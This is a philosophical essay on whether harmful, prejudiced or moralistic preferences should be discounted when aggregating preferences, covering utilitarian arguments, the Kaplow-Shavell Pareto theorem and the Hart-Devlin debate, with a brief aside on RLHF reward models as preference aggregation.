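# Harm, Offense and Rights as Narrow Rules for Discounting Preferences

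## Preferences, aggregation and the case for leaving some out

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Voters do this in elections, and economists do it when they rank policies by how well each would satisfy the public. Most methods use preferences as given. Yet some preferences seem to deserve less weight than others, or none, such as a sadist's wish to see someone suffer, a bigot's wish to be rid of the neighbors, or a busybody's wish to decide what other people read. Someone has to decide which preferences these are, and that person gains power over everyone else's values.

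One proposal is to discount preferences only under a narrow rule. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, Joel Feinberg's offense principle and the idea of individual rights all began as answers to the question of when law or society may interfere with a person. But each supplies a fairly short test that a decision-maker could also use to decide which preferences to discount.

### What gets added up

A preference, in the technical sense, is a comparison between two options, x and y, which may be candidates, policies or whole states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the standard model, in which each person has a preference ordering over the options. The ordering is complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (anyone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z). An aggregation rule, such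 as pairwise majority voting, takes everyone's orderings and returns one social ranking.

An ordering shows which option a person favors but not by how much. Theorists represent that with a number called utility, which stands for how far an outcome satisfies the person's preferences or, on another reading, how happy it makes the person. Suppose three flatmates are buying a sofa. Two slightly prefer the cheap one, by 1 unit each, and the third, who has a bad back, prefers the firm one by 5. The cheap sofa wins a majority vote 2 to 1, but the firm one wins 5 to 2 if they add up utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general result that, when stakes differ, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

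A weighted sum of utilities has the form W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each u is one person's utility and each a is that person's weight. Classical utilitarianism sets every weight to 1. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, recounts John Harsanyi's proof that social welfare must be a weighted sum if individuals and society both obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and if society is indifferent whenever every individual is. If we also require that it not matter who is who, the weights must be equal.

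Those weights apply to whole persons, so they are a poor tool for dealing with bigotry. Lowering a bigot's weight would discount the bigot's toothache and need for a pension along with the prejudice. A proposal to discount only the prejudice therefore has to separate each person's utility by source.

Two more ideas set the limits of the debate. One is the Pareto principle, that x is socially better than y if everyone prefers x to y. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, calls this the weak version and contrasts it with a strong one, on which x is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers y. The other idea is welfarism, which Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. Utilitarianism is welfarism plus the claim that the utilities should be added up. A welfarist might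 instead look to the worst-off person or give extra weight to equality, but cannot treat utility differently according to its source.

The Pareto principle is by far the more modest of the two, since it applies only where everyone agrees. In the disputes that follow, someone nearly always objects, usually the victim, so the principle doesn't apply. The problems come from adding up preferences and from the welfarist ban on asking where those preferences come from.

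### Two cases against counting everything

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism For and Against*. The presence of a small racial minority in a society is neutral or mildly beneficial to the other citizens' ordinary interests. But the majority is so prejudiced that it finds the sight of these people, or even the knowledge that they are there, very disagreeable. Efforts to change the majority's feelings would be slow and would probably fail. Someone proposes removing the minority. If the minority is small enough and the majority uncomfortable enough, a utilitarian calculation may well favor removal.

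Counting happiness instead of preferences, as Ng would in most cases where the two differ, does not help. The prejudiced citizens in this story really are uncomfortable, and a utilitarian is committed to counting their discomfort like any other experience.

Williams thought that a utilitarian had a reason, from within utilitarianism, to leave a majority's distress at a minority's presence out of the calculation altogether. If he works out the sum without that distress, the minority stays, because it does no harm. The distress is then irrational by utilitarian standards. A thoroughgoing utilitarian who noticed such a feeling in himself would try to discount it, so it would be odd for him to give it full weight in others. He should therefore adopt the principle that no discomfort counts if people have it only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

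Williams meant this as a trap as much as a suggestion. He was mainly concerned with two other characters: George, a chemist who hates the thought of taking a job in weapons research, and Jim, who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them himself. If the first-round total favors the job and the shooting, the same principle discounts George's revulsion and Jim's horror. A rule meant to exclude racists' feelings also excludes those of people of conscience, because its only test is whether a feeling conflicts with that total.

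Sen's comparison, which Chang retells, is more abstract and isolates the point better. In state x, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state y, the government has moved some wealth from person 2 to person 1. In state z, it has instead let person 1, a sadist, torture person 2. Sen stipulates that each person has the same utility in z as in y. With made-up figures, person 1 might go from 3 to 8 and person 2 from 12 to 9, so the total rises from 15 to 17 either way. A welfarist therefore has to rate the tax and the torture as equally good.

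Real torture would probably never produce such neat figures, but the case depends only on whether a reader who accepts them still sees a difference between y and z. Nearly everyone does, and that difference can only lie in something other than the amounts of utility.

According to Sen, rejecting welfarism requires less than John Rawls supposed. Rawls had held that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself, but welfarism already fails if one merely disregards such pleasure, or counts it as valuable but worth less than the pleasure of eating or working. Even a small discount for sadism is therefore incompatible with welfarism. Discounting thus loses one apparent advantage over exclusion, that of being a smaller departure from counting everyone's satisfactions alike.

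### Why a discount is not enough

Discounting prejudiced preferences by a fixed percentage does not protect a minority from a large enough majority. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would each gain 1 unit of utility from the expulsion of 10 people, who would each lose 50. The gains total 1,000 and the losses 500, so expulsion increases total utility. Discounting the prejudiced gains by 90% reduces them to 100, which is too little to justify expulsion. But if the town had 10,000 prejudiced people, their discounted gains would total 1,000 and again exceed the losses.

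| Prejudiced people | Weight on the prejudice | Gain that counts | Loss to the ten | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | Expulsion |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 500 | Staying |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | Expulsion |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 | Staying |

In general, suppose n people gain g each, m people lose l each, and the gains have weight w. Expulsion has the higher total whenever w × n × g is greater than m × l, which is the same as n/m being greater than l/(w × g). At full weight, the tipping point in this town is 50 prejudiced people for each victim. At a weight of 0.1 it is 500, and at 0.01 it is 5,000, a ratio that a group of ten people in a large city could easily face. Only a weight of zero removes the tipping point, since any discount short of 100% just raises it.

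Chang makes the same point against the utilitarian R. M. Hare, who replied to such cases that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But desires that are not especially intense can still outweigh that suffering if there are enough haters or few enough victims.

Capping the total of the prejudiced gains would leave the smallest minorities exposed. Suppose these gains can never add up to more than 400, however many people share them. The cap protects the ten, who stand to lose 500, but not a group of seven, who stand to lose 350.

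### Filtering what goes in or what comes out

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, describes two points at which collective choice can exclude preferences. With an input filter, the decision-maker refuses to count certain preferences when adding them up. What Goodin calls an output filter, or output constraint, rules out certain results however much people want them. Constitutional rights mostly work as output constraints. For example, a court that strikes down an expulsion order forbids the government to expel people, regardless of what was in the voters' minds.

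Goodin shows in a footnote that taking expulsion off the agenda before anyone votes does not turn an output constraint into an input filter. If the town may not consider expulsion, it still has to decide whether one of the ten may open a shop on the main square, and a thousand people's dislike of seeing them there counts at full weight in that decision and the next. The town could also forbid every decision that might stir the prejudice, but then residents with ordinary views about parking on the square would have no way to register those views.

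Input filters have a different gap. Suppose that the expulsion would free ten houses, and that a thousand unprejudiced townspeople would each gain 1 unit from lower rents. The filter would have nothing to remove, so the total would again be 1,000 to 500 for expulsion, and only a rule against the result would stop it. Excluding preferences therefore solves the problem that prejudice creates, but not the general problem that many small gains can add up to outweigh a minority's losses. Goodin grants that output constraints are useful as a second line of defense.

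Goodin still wants the filter for reasons of respect. He thinks a state insults a person by counting other citizens' wish to humiliate them, even if it then blocks the humiliation because of a right. The argument has some force, but the institution he proposes falls far short of it. He would extend the rules of parliamentary debate so that legislators could not voice racist reasons in the chamber. They could still vote exactly as their prejudiced constituents wished, so the preferences would still count, and Goodin admits that the arrangement would be little more than a polite fiction.

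It is harder to say what entitles anyone to filter preferences. Goodin looks for grounds that a utilitarian can accept, drawn from people's own preferences. People sometimes wish they did not have a certain desire, and leaving it out then serves their deeper wishes. They may also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. A more ingenious argument is that the sadist has a stake in public respect for human dignity, since he enjoys degrading a person only because society recognizes that a person has more dignity than a dog.

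None of these arguments does much to exclude the bigots' preferences in Williams's town. The bigots may be content with their prejudice. They want the minority gone, not humiliated, so their preference doesn't depend on recognizing the minority's dignity. Mutual forbearance gives them no reason to hold back if they will never need the favor returned. Goodin concedes this about what he calls persistent minorities, whose protection ultimately depends on the majority's moral principles. He also borrows an argument from Harsanyi about the limits of human sympathy, but that is already a moral test and has to be defended on its own merits. So in the case where exclusion matters most, the preferences themselves seem to provide no grounds for excluding them.

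The test must then come from outside, and officials will apply it, which Goodin acknowledges is a form of paternalism. He wants officials to have enough freedom to override citizens' bad preferences, but not so much that they escape citizens' control, and he relies on voters to judge afterwards whether the overriding was justified. This does little to protect people whose values officials have misjudged, particularly if most voters share the misjudgment.

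A broad instruction to leave out perverse preferences lets whoever applies it leave out any preference they find perverse. People who distrust a filter's designer therefore tend to prefer a narrow filter, with a test short enough for outsiders to check and little room for the designer's own values.

Developers of AI language models face the same question because of how they train them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks, the developers fit a reward model, a function that predicts which responses people will favor, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The single score has to settle any disagreement among annotators, so fitting the reward model is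 a form of preference aggregation, whether or not the developers think of it that way. The data don't record why an annotator picked a response, so a pick made out of contempt for some group looks the same as one made for accuracy.

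## The view that every preference should count

The surest way to stop a filter's designer from misusing it is to have no filter. Some utilitarians and economists think that counting every preference is also right in itself, and that the cases that seem to call for a filter are either unreal or misleading.

### Setting one's own ideals aside

R. M. Hare argued for this view in "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He asks anyone making a moral decision to imagine being in each affected person's position in turn, with that person's desires instead of their own, and to do what they would want overall. Decision-makers have to set aside their own ideals along with their other desires. Those ideals count only because the decision-maker is usually one of the people affected, and they weigh no more than anyone else's equally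 strong desires.

By this standard, an official who excludes the bigots' preferences because bigotry is vile has cheated. The official's hatred of bigotry is one more ideal and should have counted once, as one citizen's desire, but the official has used it to decide which of the other citizens' desires count at all.

Hare does make one adjustment, which is to count the desires people would have if they were fully informed and clear-headed about their own interests. That could remove a prejudice based on a factual mistake, such as a belief that the minority spreads disease. It is little use against a sadist who has his facts right, and Hare does not rely on it in that case.

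In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), the Harvard legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell object that censoring only some preferences gives someone the power to choose which ones, and they ask who that should be and on what grounds they would choose. Censoring can also backfire. A planner who ignores the pleasure a sadist takes in cruelty will think him worse off than he is. If the planner favors the worse off, the sadist gets more money and may spend some of it on cruelty.

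Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answered that one can just as easily ask who decides any moral question, including whether to be a welfarist and of which kind, and that each of us has to work out the answer. That is a fair reply to a fellow theorist, but it does not help people who disagree with the official whose filter applies to them. Welfarists have a milder version of the same problem, because someone still has to decide how to measure utility, how to compare it between people, and whether to give extra weight to the badly off.

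### Are the troubling cases fantastic?

J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the half defending utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. In passages that Chang quotes, Smart says sadists repel us because in our universe they invariably do harm. A utilitarian already counts the victim's pain, so discounting the sadist's pleasure as well would count the harm twice.

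If Smart is right, the repugnance should fade when we hold the harm constant. Sen's comparison of the tax with the torture holds it constant, and for most readers the repugnance doesn't fade. Smart could reply that a feeling formed in response to real sadists won't disappear because a philosopher has stipulated the figures. Hare based a theory of moral education on this kind of reply.

Hare imagines an archangel, able to work out the best action in any situation, who has to bring up ordinary children. The archangel would instill general principles that the children could not break without great repugnance, because if they tried to calculate the best action every time, they would lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favor. In choosing the principles, it would weight each case in proportion to the chance that the children will meet it, so very rare cases would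 have almost no influence.

A critic describes a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews is so intense that it outweighs all the suffering involved. Hare accepts that, on his theory, this desire ought to prevail. He thinks our horror at this conclusion is no evidence against it, because our principles were never meant for such an unlikely case. He adds that a sadist's desires would not normally prevail. The victim's suffering usually outweighs the sadist's pleasure, other people can offer the sadist substitute pleasures or even a cure, and satisfying the sadist's desires would have enormous side effects.

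Those reasons are persuasive for one sadist and one victim, but they do not answer Chang's point about numbers. Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, had conceded that point in a passage Chang quotes, where he wrote that killing all the Jews would maximize utility if the ratio of Nazis to Jews were large enough. Hare later answered that it is better to push institutions to get people to give up harmful desires. But, as Chang says, we would oppose genocide just as firmly if we knew that the hatred could never change.

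Hare might say that intuitions are no more reliable about extreme ratios than about extreme desires. But a very small minority living among hostile neighbors is not unusual, and Chang also asks about milder cases, such as whether racist preferences should count as a reason for segregation, or xenophobic ones for restricting immigration. In these cases, the intolerant preferences need only tip a close decision. Courts have had to deal with such questions. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of her interracial remarriage. Private biases may be beyond the law's reach, the Court wrote, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". Hare can't dismiss intuitions about cases like this one as products of a training meant for other situations.

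His theory leaves room for a filter. Officials who add up preferences are not archangels either, and a firm rule against counting malice might give better results in the cases they actually face. Kaplow and Shavell likewise allow that principles of fairness can be useful proxies for policies that raise welfare, and that antipathy to sadism helps to socialize people. A welfarist can therefore accept a filter as a working rule, but not as one that has authority even when people would be better off without it.

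### A proof that a filter can leave everyone worse off

Kaplow and Shavell's main argument does not depend on how likely any case is. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they consider any standard that ranks states of the world partly by something other than people's utilities. If the standard is also continuous, in a sense explained below, it will sometimes rank one state above another even though everyone prefers the second. A filter is such a standard because its rankings depend partly on where utility comes from. The proof has four steps.

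1. Find two states, V and W, in which each person has the same utility but which the standard ranks differently, say V above W. There must be such a pair, or the standard would depend on utilities alone.
2. Take some good that everyone wants more of, such as money, and give everyone in W a little extra. Call the result W⁺. Everyone is better off in W⁺ than in W, and therefore better off than in V.
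3. Assume that the standard is continuous in this good, so that a small enough addition changes a state's score by as little as we like. If V scores r points more than W, make the addition so small that W⁺ scores less than r points above W.
4. V then still scores higher than W⁺, although everyone prefers W⁺. This violates even the weak Pareto principle.

A feud between two neighbors that affects nobody else illustrates how this applies to a filter. Under a rule requiring quiet, each neighbor gets 10 units of utility from ordinary comforts. Without the rule, each plays loud music to annoy the other. Each then loses 2 units of comfort but gains 2 units of pleasure from the other's annoyance. The filter leaves out the spiteful pleasure and adds up the rest.

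| State | Comfort, each | Spite, each | Utility, each | Filtered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (V) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Noise (W) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Noise plus a small payment (W⁺) | 8.5 | 2 | 10.5 | 17 |

Both neighbors prefer noise with the payment, but the filter favors quiet. The same conflict arises for any payment worth less than 2 units to each of them. If spite is given weight w instead of being excluded, the conflict arises only when the payment is worth less than 2 × (1 − w) to each, which is 0.2 units at a weight of 0.9. Only full weight removes the conflict. In the prejudiced town, however, only a weight of zero protected the ten against a majority of any size, so no fixed weight can both remove the conflict between the neighbors and the filter and guarantee that protection.

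Oddly, the theorem rules out a continuous filter aimed at Jill's prejudice but not the cruder penalty of halving the weight on all her utility, even in matters unrelated to her prejudice, such as a toothache. This is because the penalty can never put a state above one that everyone, including Jill, prefers. In a footnote to their reply to Chang, Kaplow and Shavell say that their definition does not formally exclude giving less to Jill because her preferences are objectionable, although they think the spirit of their arguments would rule out many such principles.

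The proof also does not show that the townspeople's prejudice should count against the ten, who do not agree to their expulsion. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a standard that goes wrong when everyone agrees should not be used anywhere. One could instead reject the Pareto principle as a universal rule, as Sen did when he found that it can conflict with individual rights. Or one could apply it only to filtered preferences. The conflict would then disappear, because both neighbors are less comfortable with the noise (8.5) than without it (10).

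Chang notes this last way out but rejects it. Both neighbors want the noise, and nobody else minds. Refusing them because their reasons are spiteful would mean telling them how to rank the things they care about in their own lives, which Chang thinks a liberal should not do.

### Putting the Pareto principle first

Chang's alternative starts from the filtered ranking and gives everyone a right to its top outcome. People can waive this right. If everyone prefers another outcome, society should choose it, whatever their reasons. The neighbors have a right to quiet, but both prefer the noise with the payment, so society should choose that. In the prejudiced town, the ten will not waive their right to stay, so the filter still applies and the prejudice is not counted.

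This theory satisfies the Pareto principle without being welfarist. The proof doesn't apply because the theory is not continuous. With no payment, quiet scores 4 points more than noise on the filter's scale, but if noise comes with a penny for each neighbor, it ranks above quiet. Kaplow and Shavell object that fairness then has only infinitesimal weight, since a billionth of a cent for each person overrides any amount of it. Limiting that trade-off, even to a trillion to one, would make the theory continuous, and the proof would then apply.

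Chang replies that fairness gives way only when everyone agrees, and otherwise outranks every welfarist consideration. He had also pointed out that continuity would exclude some purely welfarist theories, such as leximin, which ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks ties by looking at the next worst off. His further remark that a penny can change utilitarian rankings too is less convincing. A penny can do that only when two options are almost equally good, whereas the filter ranks quiet well above noise. The better defense is that a penny can determine whether everyone agrees.

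The theory also violates independence, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the council could let only the first neighbor use a shared yard, giving that neighbor 12 units of comfort and the other 6, with no spite involved. The filtered totals are 20 for quiet, 18 for the yard rule and 17 for noise with the payment. If the council cannot enforce quiet, the neighbors disagree about the remaining two options, so the filtered totals settle the ranking and the yard rule comes first. If the council can enforce quiet, both neighbors are entitled to it and agree to trade it for noise with the payment. Noise with the payment now ranks above the yard rule, although neither option has changed and nobody ends up with quiet.

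Kaplow and Shavell call such reversals absurd. Their example is a rich man whose right to avoid losing a cent blocks relief for a starving population. Chang calls this example a straw man, because no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle anyone to that starting point. But the neighbors' case produces a reversal without any such premise. Chang's general defense is that reversals come with any right people can trade, because what they will accept in exchange depends on what they could otherwise insist on. He seems right, but this makes the list of options important. A council that favored the first neighbor could get the yard rule by declaring quiet unenforceable. Whoever draws up the options would then have some of the discretion that a narrow filter was meant to remove.

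Chang expects few of these complications in practice. Among millions of people, at least one will almost certainly prefer the fair outcome, if only because they believe in fairness. Officials could therefore use the plain filter and depart from it only when they can identify a change that everyone wants. Kaplow and Shavell consider the rarity of unanimity irrelevant because their argument is about which standards are acceptable in principle.

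Later exchanges have narrowed the dispute. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied to a comment by Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang, who accepted the theorem for a single society in which everyone's utility function is fixed. The critics added that welfarism, as social choice theorists understand it, also requires the same rule for every possible set of utility functions, and that establishing this takes stronger assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but thought this beside the point, since the principles they oppose already depend on more than utility within a single society. This is true of a filter, which ranks quiet above noise for the same two neighbors.

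Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, grants that the proof is valid but argues that it provides no independent reason to accept any part of Kaplow and Shavell's welfare economics. The Pareto principle ranks states of the world, including purely imaginary ones, but ranking a state higher does not by itself imply that anyone should bring it about. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who departs from welfarism will sometimes have to adopt a policy that makes everyone worse off. That follows only if one should always bring about the state one ranks highest. Someone who thinks quiet is the better state, but also thinks a council shouldn't impose it on two people who don't want it, can accept the proof and still let the neighbors' feud continue.

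## The view that majority moral disapproval should count

A utilitarian who counts every preference treats moral disapproval as one more desire to satisfy. Some lawyers and philosophers instead give it weight because they think a society may protect its morality just as it protects its government. The best-known dispute over that claim began in Britain in 1957, when a government committee chaired by John Wolfenden reported on the laws governing homosexuality and prostitution.

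Sex between men was then a crime in England, even in private. The committee voted 12 to 1 to legalize it for consenting adults. It also unanimously proposed keeping prostitution legal but driving it off the streets, because soliciting was a nuisance to ordinary citizens. The committee thought the criminal law had to preserve public order and decency, protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and guard the vulnerable against exploitation and corruption. It considered private morality outside those aims "not the law's business". The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found these principles strikingly similar to those of Mill, whose harm principle permits coercion only to prevent harm to others.

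### Devlin's case for enforcing a shared morality

In *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture to the British Academy, the High Court judge Patrick Devlin (1959) attacked the committee's principle, though not its recommendations. He started from existing law, under which someone who kills a person at that person's request is still guilty of murder. Devlin argued that if the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, they could waive its protection. Since they cannot, he concluded that the law must also uphold moral principles that society requires everyone to observe, such as the sanctity of life. He added the examples of duelling, suicide pacts and incest between brother and sister, all of which people can do in private without offending anyone.

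Devlin also thought the committee was still enforcing morality under another name. It wanted to keep the laws against living off a prostitute's earnings because it considered this exploitation, although it had found that the arrangement was mostly voluntary and suited both sides. Devlin replied that a pimp generally exploits a prostitute no more than an impresario exploits an actress. If "exploitation" covers both, it covers almost any immorality that involves two people. This is a good point, and it applies to any narrow rule whose key word can be read broadly.

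Devlin's positive argument was that a society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live. Monogamy came to England as a Christian doctrine, but it is now "built into the house in which we live", and non-Christians have to accept it too. If people lose their agreement on how to live, the society disintegrates, so it may suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses treason. He also argued that no one can mark off a private sphere in advance. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but a society in which half the population did so would be in trouble, and no theory sets the number at which the law may step in.

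Devlin identified a society's morality by the judgment of the reasonable man of English law, not by counting how many people hold each view. The reasonable man is an ordinary person whose judgment may be largely a matter of feeling, and Devlin imagined him as a juror. For Devlin, a practice is immoral for the law's purposes if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree, after discussion, that it is.

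Devlin wanted the law to tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows. He thought it should stop tolerating a practice only when ordinary people feel real "intolerance, indignation, and disgust" toward it and also judge, calmly, that it injures society. He added that lawmakers should respect privacy where they can and act slowly, because indignation can fade within a generation.

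### Hart's replies

Hart replied in lectures published as *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), objecting in part that Devlin had no evidence. Devlin had said that history shows loosening morals are often the first stage of collapse, but he gave no example of a society that fell because it stopped enforcing its sexual code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, Hart granted that every society needs some shared morality, such as rules on violence, honesty, promises and property. But the harm principle already supports those rules, and Devlin's argument requires that society also need rules whose breach harms no one in particular.

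The claim that a change in morality destroys a society could be made true by defining a society as whatever morality it has at the moment. Hart pointed out that we could then never say that a society's morality had changed, only that one society had vanished and another had replaced it. Such a "destruction" might leave everyone alive, housed and at peace with one another, so it is hard to see why preventing it would justify sending anyone to prison.

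Devlin later said the danger arises in the interval between an old morality and a new one. He thought people accept their morality as a whole, so doubt about one part spreads to the rest. In The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, the philosopher C. L. Ten replies that only parts of a morality are in dispute at any one time, and the other parts can still hold a society together. Devlin offered no evidence that losing one part means losing the rest. Ten also rejects the drunkenness example. If heavy drinking weakens people, it does so whether or not their neighbors approve of it, so the damage does not come from breaching a shared morality.

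Even a well-founded fear of collapse might not justify enforcement. Hart argued that a society devoted to the cruel persecution of a racial or religious minority might do better to disintegrate. He distinguished positive morality, which is what a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the general principles by which anyone may judge a group's institutions and its positive morality. Devlin's claim that a society may do what it must to survive is itself a principle of critical morality. He could hardly rely on that principle and object to others using different ones to criticize the majority's convictions.

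People can be distressed just by knowing that conduct they think wicked goes on in private. Hart refused to treat this distress, which Feinberg later called bare-knowledge offense, as a harm that the law should prevent. He argued that punishing people for causing it amounts to punishing them because others object to what they do, and would leave them free to do only what nobody seriously minds. An aggregator who excludes disapproval but counts this distress has the same problem, since the people who disapprove most will usually be the most distressed.

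Hart also used a recent case, *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), to show how much discretion a jury can acquire. The House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes. The prosecution needed to show only that he had agreed to do something that a jury thought might lead another person morally astray. Hart complained that almost any joint activity was now criminal if a jury later thought it immoral. Devlin had valued juries as a restraint on lawmakers. They can be one, but a person trying to stay within the law cannot ask the jury beforehand what it will consider immoral.

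### Dworkin on what makes a conviction moral

In 1966 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection. He accepted that lawmakers could consider a community's morality, but denied that Devlin's test would identify it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* summarizes his point that people are not arguing morally when they prejudge, parrot, rationalize or merely express emotion.

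Suppose a man wants the law to forbid sex between men. If his reason is that such men are inferior, that is prejudice. If he says only that the thought makes him sick, he has described an aversion and still has to say what is wrong with the act. If he claims that it ruins the health, and keeps claiming this after doctors show him that it is false, he is rationalizing. If he says that everybody knows it is wrong, he is repeating other people's views. Many people like him could feel as much disgust as Devlin required without any of them holding a moral conviction on the matter.

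This is an input filter, because it lets through only disapproval that rests on a moral reason. It has two weaknesses. Many people who are revolted by cruelty to animals, an example Devlin used, could say little more than that it revolts them, and people disagree about whether an emotional response can be a moral one. The filter also requires officials to judge the quality of citizens' reasons, which gives officials considerable power over people who cannot express themselves well. Dworkin later proposed a different filter, aimed at preferences about what other people get.

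### Seventy against five

In a hypothetical town of 75 people, 70 disapprove of a private practice with strength 1 each, and the other five value it at 10 each. If disapproval counts, the total favors a ban by 70 to 50, even if no one can name any effect the practice has on the 70 apart from their disapproval. Leaving disapproval out favors allowing the practice by 50 to 0.

Devlin's lecture gives the seventy little support, though he may seem to be on their side. He said that a majority's dislike of a practice is "not nearly enough", and disapproval of strength 1 sounds like mere dislike. Ten cites his later remark that an ardent minority may carry more weight than an apathetic majority, and the five fit the description of an ardent minority fairly well. A jury might not be unanimous either, since twelve people drawn at random from this town would include at least one of the five about 59%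 of the time. The five might still vote with the others if, as Devlin believed, most people who break the shared morality know that they are doing wrong. Ten doubts this, because people often regard such things as matters of taste.

Devlin's own conduct suggests that he did not think even widespread disapproval was always enough to justify a ban. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he publicly joined other senior judges in 1965 in urging Parliament to legalize sex between men, although many later writers have assumed that he opposed it. Parliament did so for England and Wales in 1967. As late as 1983, only 17% of the British public thought that gay sex was not wrong at all. The Encyclopedia estimates that the figure in 1959 was below 10%, which would mean that Devlin supported legalization even though about nine in ten people disapproved of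 gay sex.

Suppose the seventy feel real disgust, at strength 5 each, for a total of 350 to 50. On Devlin's best argument, the disgust matters as a sign that the practice may be damaging something all 75 people depend on, so the ban still would not follow from the total. Ten reads the argument this way and points out that Mill could accept it in principle, because damage to a society's institutions is harm to others. Mill and Devlin would disagree only about the facts. An aggregator who accepted this reading would add up the expected damage and leave out the disgust, since counting both would count the same danger twice.

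If each of the 75 people would lose 100 units in a collapse, or 7,500 in all, and a ban would remove any risk of one, the result depends on how likely the practice is to cause a collapse. The second row of the table covers the case where 25 of the original 70 have a moral reason of the kind Dworkin asked for.

| What counts against the practice | Total against | Value to the five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
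| All disapproval, at strength 1 | 70 | 50 | Ban |
| Disapproval that rests on a moral reason | 25 | 50 | No ban |
| A 0.1% chance of collapse | 7.5 | 50 | No ban |
| A 1% chance of collapse | 75 | 50 | Ban |

Any probability above about 0.7% is enough to justify a ban. With stakes this high, even modest evidence would make Devlin's argument strong, but without evidence it is dangerous, because anyone can describe a catastrophe and put its probability at 1%. Ten therefore places the burden of proof on those who want to take away other people's freedom. He denies that a society's sincere belief in the danger is enough, since the same standard would also excuse religious and racial persecution.

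Devlin sometimes relied on another argument, which Hart called the conservative thesis. The thesis is that the majority may defend its moral environment from change simply because it values that environment, whether or not collapse is likely, so disapproval does count in its own right. Devlin defended this by appealing to democracy, in which the will of the people must finally prevail. Ten replies that a dictatorship with mass support and no elections would then qualify as democratic. The argument also doesn't explain why the seventy's wish to live in a town without the practice should override what the practice is worth to the five.

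### Legal moralism without the majority

In the mid-1960s, criminal law theorists generally thought that Hart had won his debate with Devlin, but opinion has since shifted. Lacey (2022) notes in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better argument.

This revival owes little to Devlin's prediction of social collapse. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to find that part of Devlin's case indefensible, but he took another part seriously. Courts punish someone who kills out of greed more severely than someone who kills out of mercy, though the victim dies in both cases. If the law is concerned only with harm, it is unclear why the killer's wickedness should affect the sentence.

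Feinberg answered that the purpose of a practice is separate from fairness within it. Football does not exist to improve the players' morals, yet referees rightly penalize a deliberate foul more heavily than an accidental one. Similarly, the criminal law can aim only to prevent harm and offense and still have to match its condemnation to how blameworthy the offender is. The reply seems sound, and it also applies to aggregating preferences. A town can insist on moral standards for how it counts preferences without counting anyone's wish to see immorality punished.

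Michael Moore, a leading modern legal moralist, holds that the wrongness of an act is always some reason to prohibit it, though other considerations often outweigh that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include liberty, privacy and the side effects of prohibition, such as the higher prices and organized crime that follow a ban on prostitution. Moore accepts that there is some reason to criminalize treachery between friends, but relies on these other considerations to rule out doing so. Antony Duff, another legal moralist, instead holds that only public wrongs are candidates for criminal law.

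Devlin wrote that a lawmaker needs to know the common belief, not the true one. Moore takes the opposite view. He thinks sex between men is not wrong, so the law has nothing to tolerate, whatever the public believes. In the town of 75, the number of people who disapprove would not matter to him. He would see a reason to forbid the practice if it were wrong, even if all 75 enjoyed it, but if it were not wrong, the disapproval of seventy people would add no reason to forbid it.

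Moore's view therefore gives no support to counting disapproval in the sum, and it avoids Hart's objection about persecuting societies. But someone has to decide what is really wrong. Devlin had relied on common belief partly so that no educated elite could claim that authority. Moore's view leaves the decision to lawmakers, so it protects the five from the majority's moral mistakes but not from the lawmakers'.

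In the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg set out to show that the only good reasons for criminal prohibitions are to prevent harm or serious offense to others. That position is awkward even for some liberals, since it seems to protect gladiators who volunteer to fight in front of a consenting audience. In the last volume, *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1990), he conceded that liberals may have to allow rare exceptions, in which preventing an evil that wrongs no one is a good reason for a ban. He still thought that harm and offense were by far the best reasons, and the only ones that often outweigh liberty.

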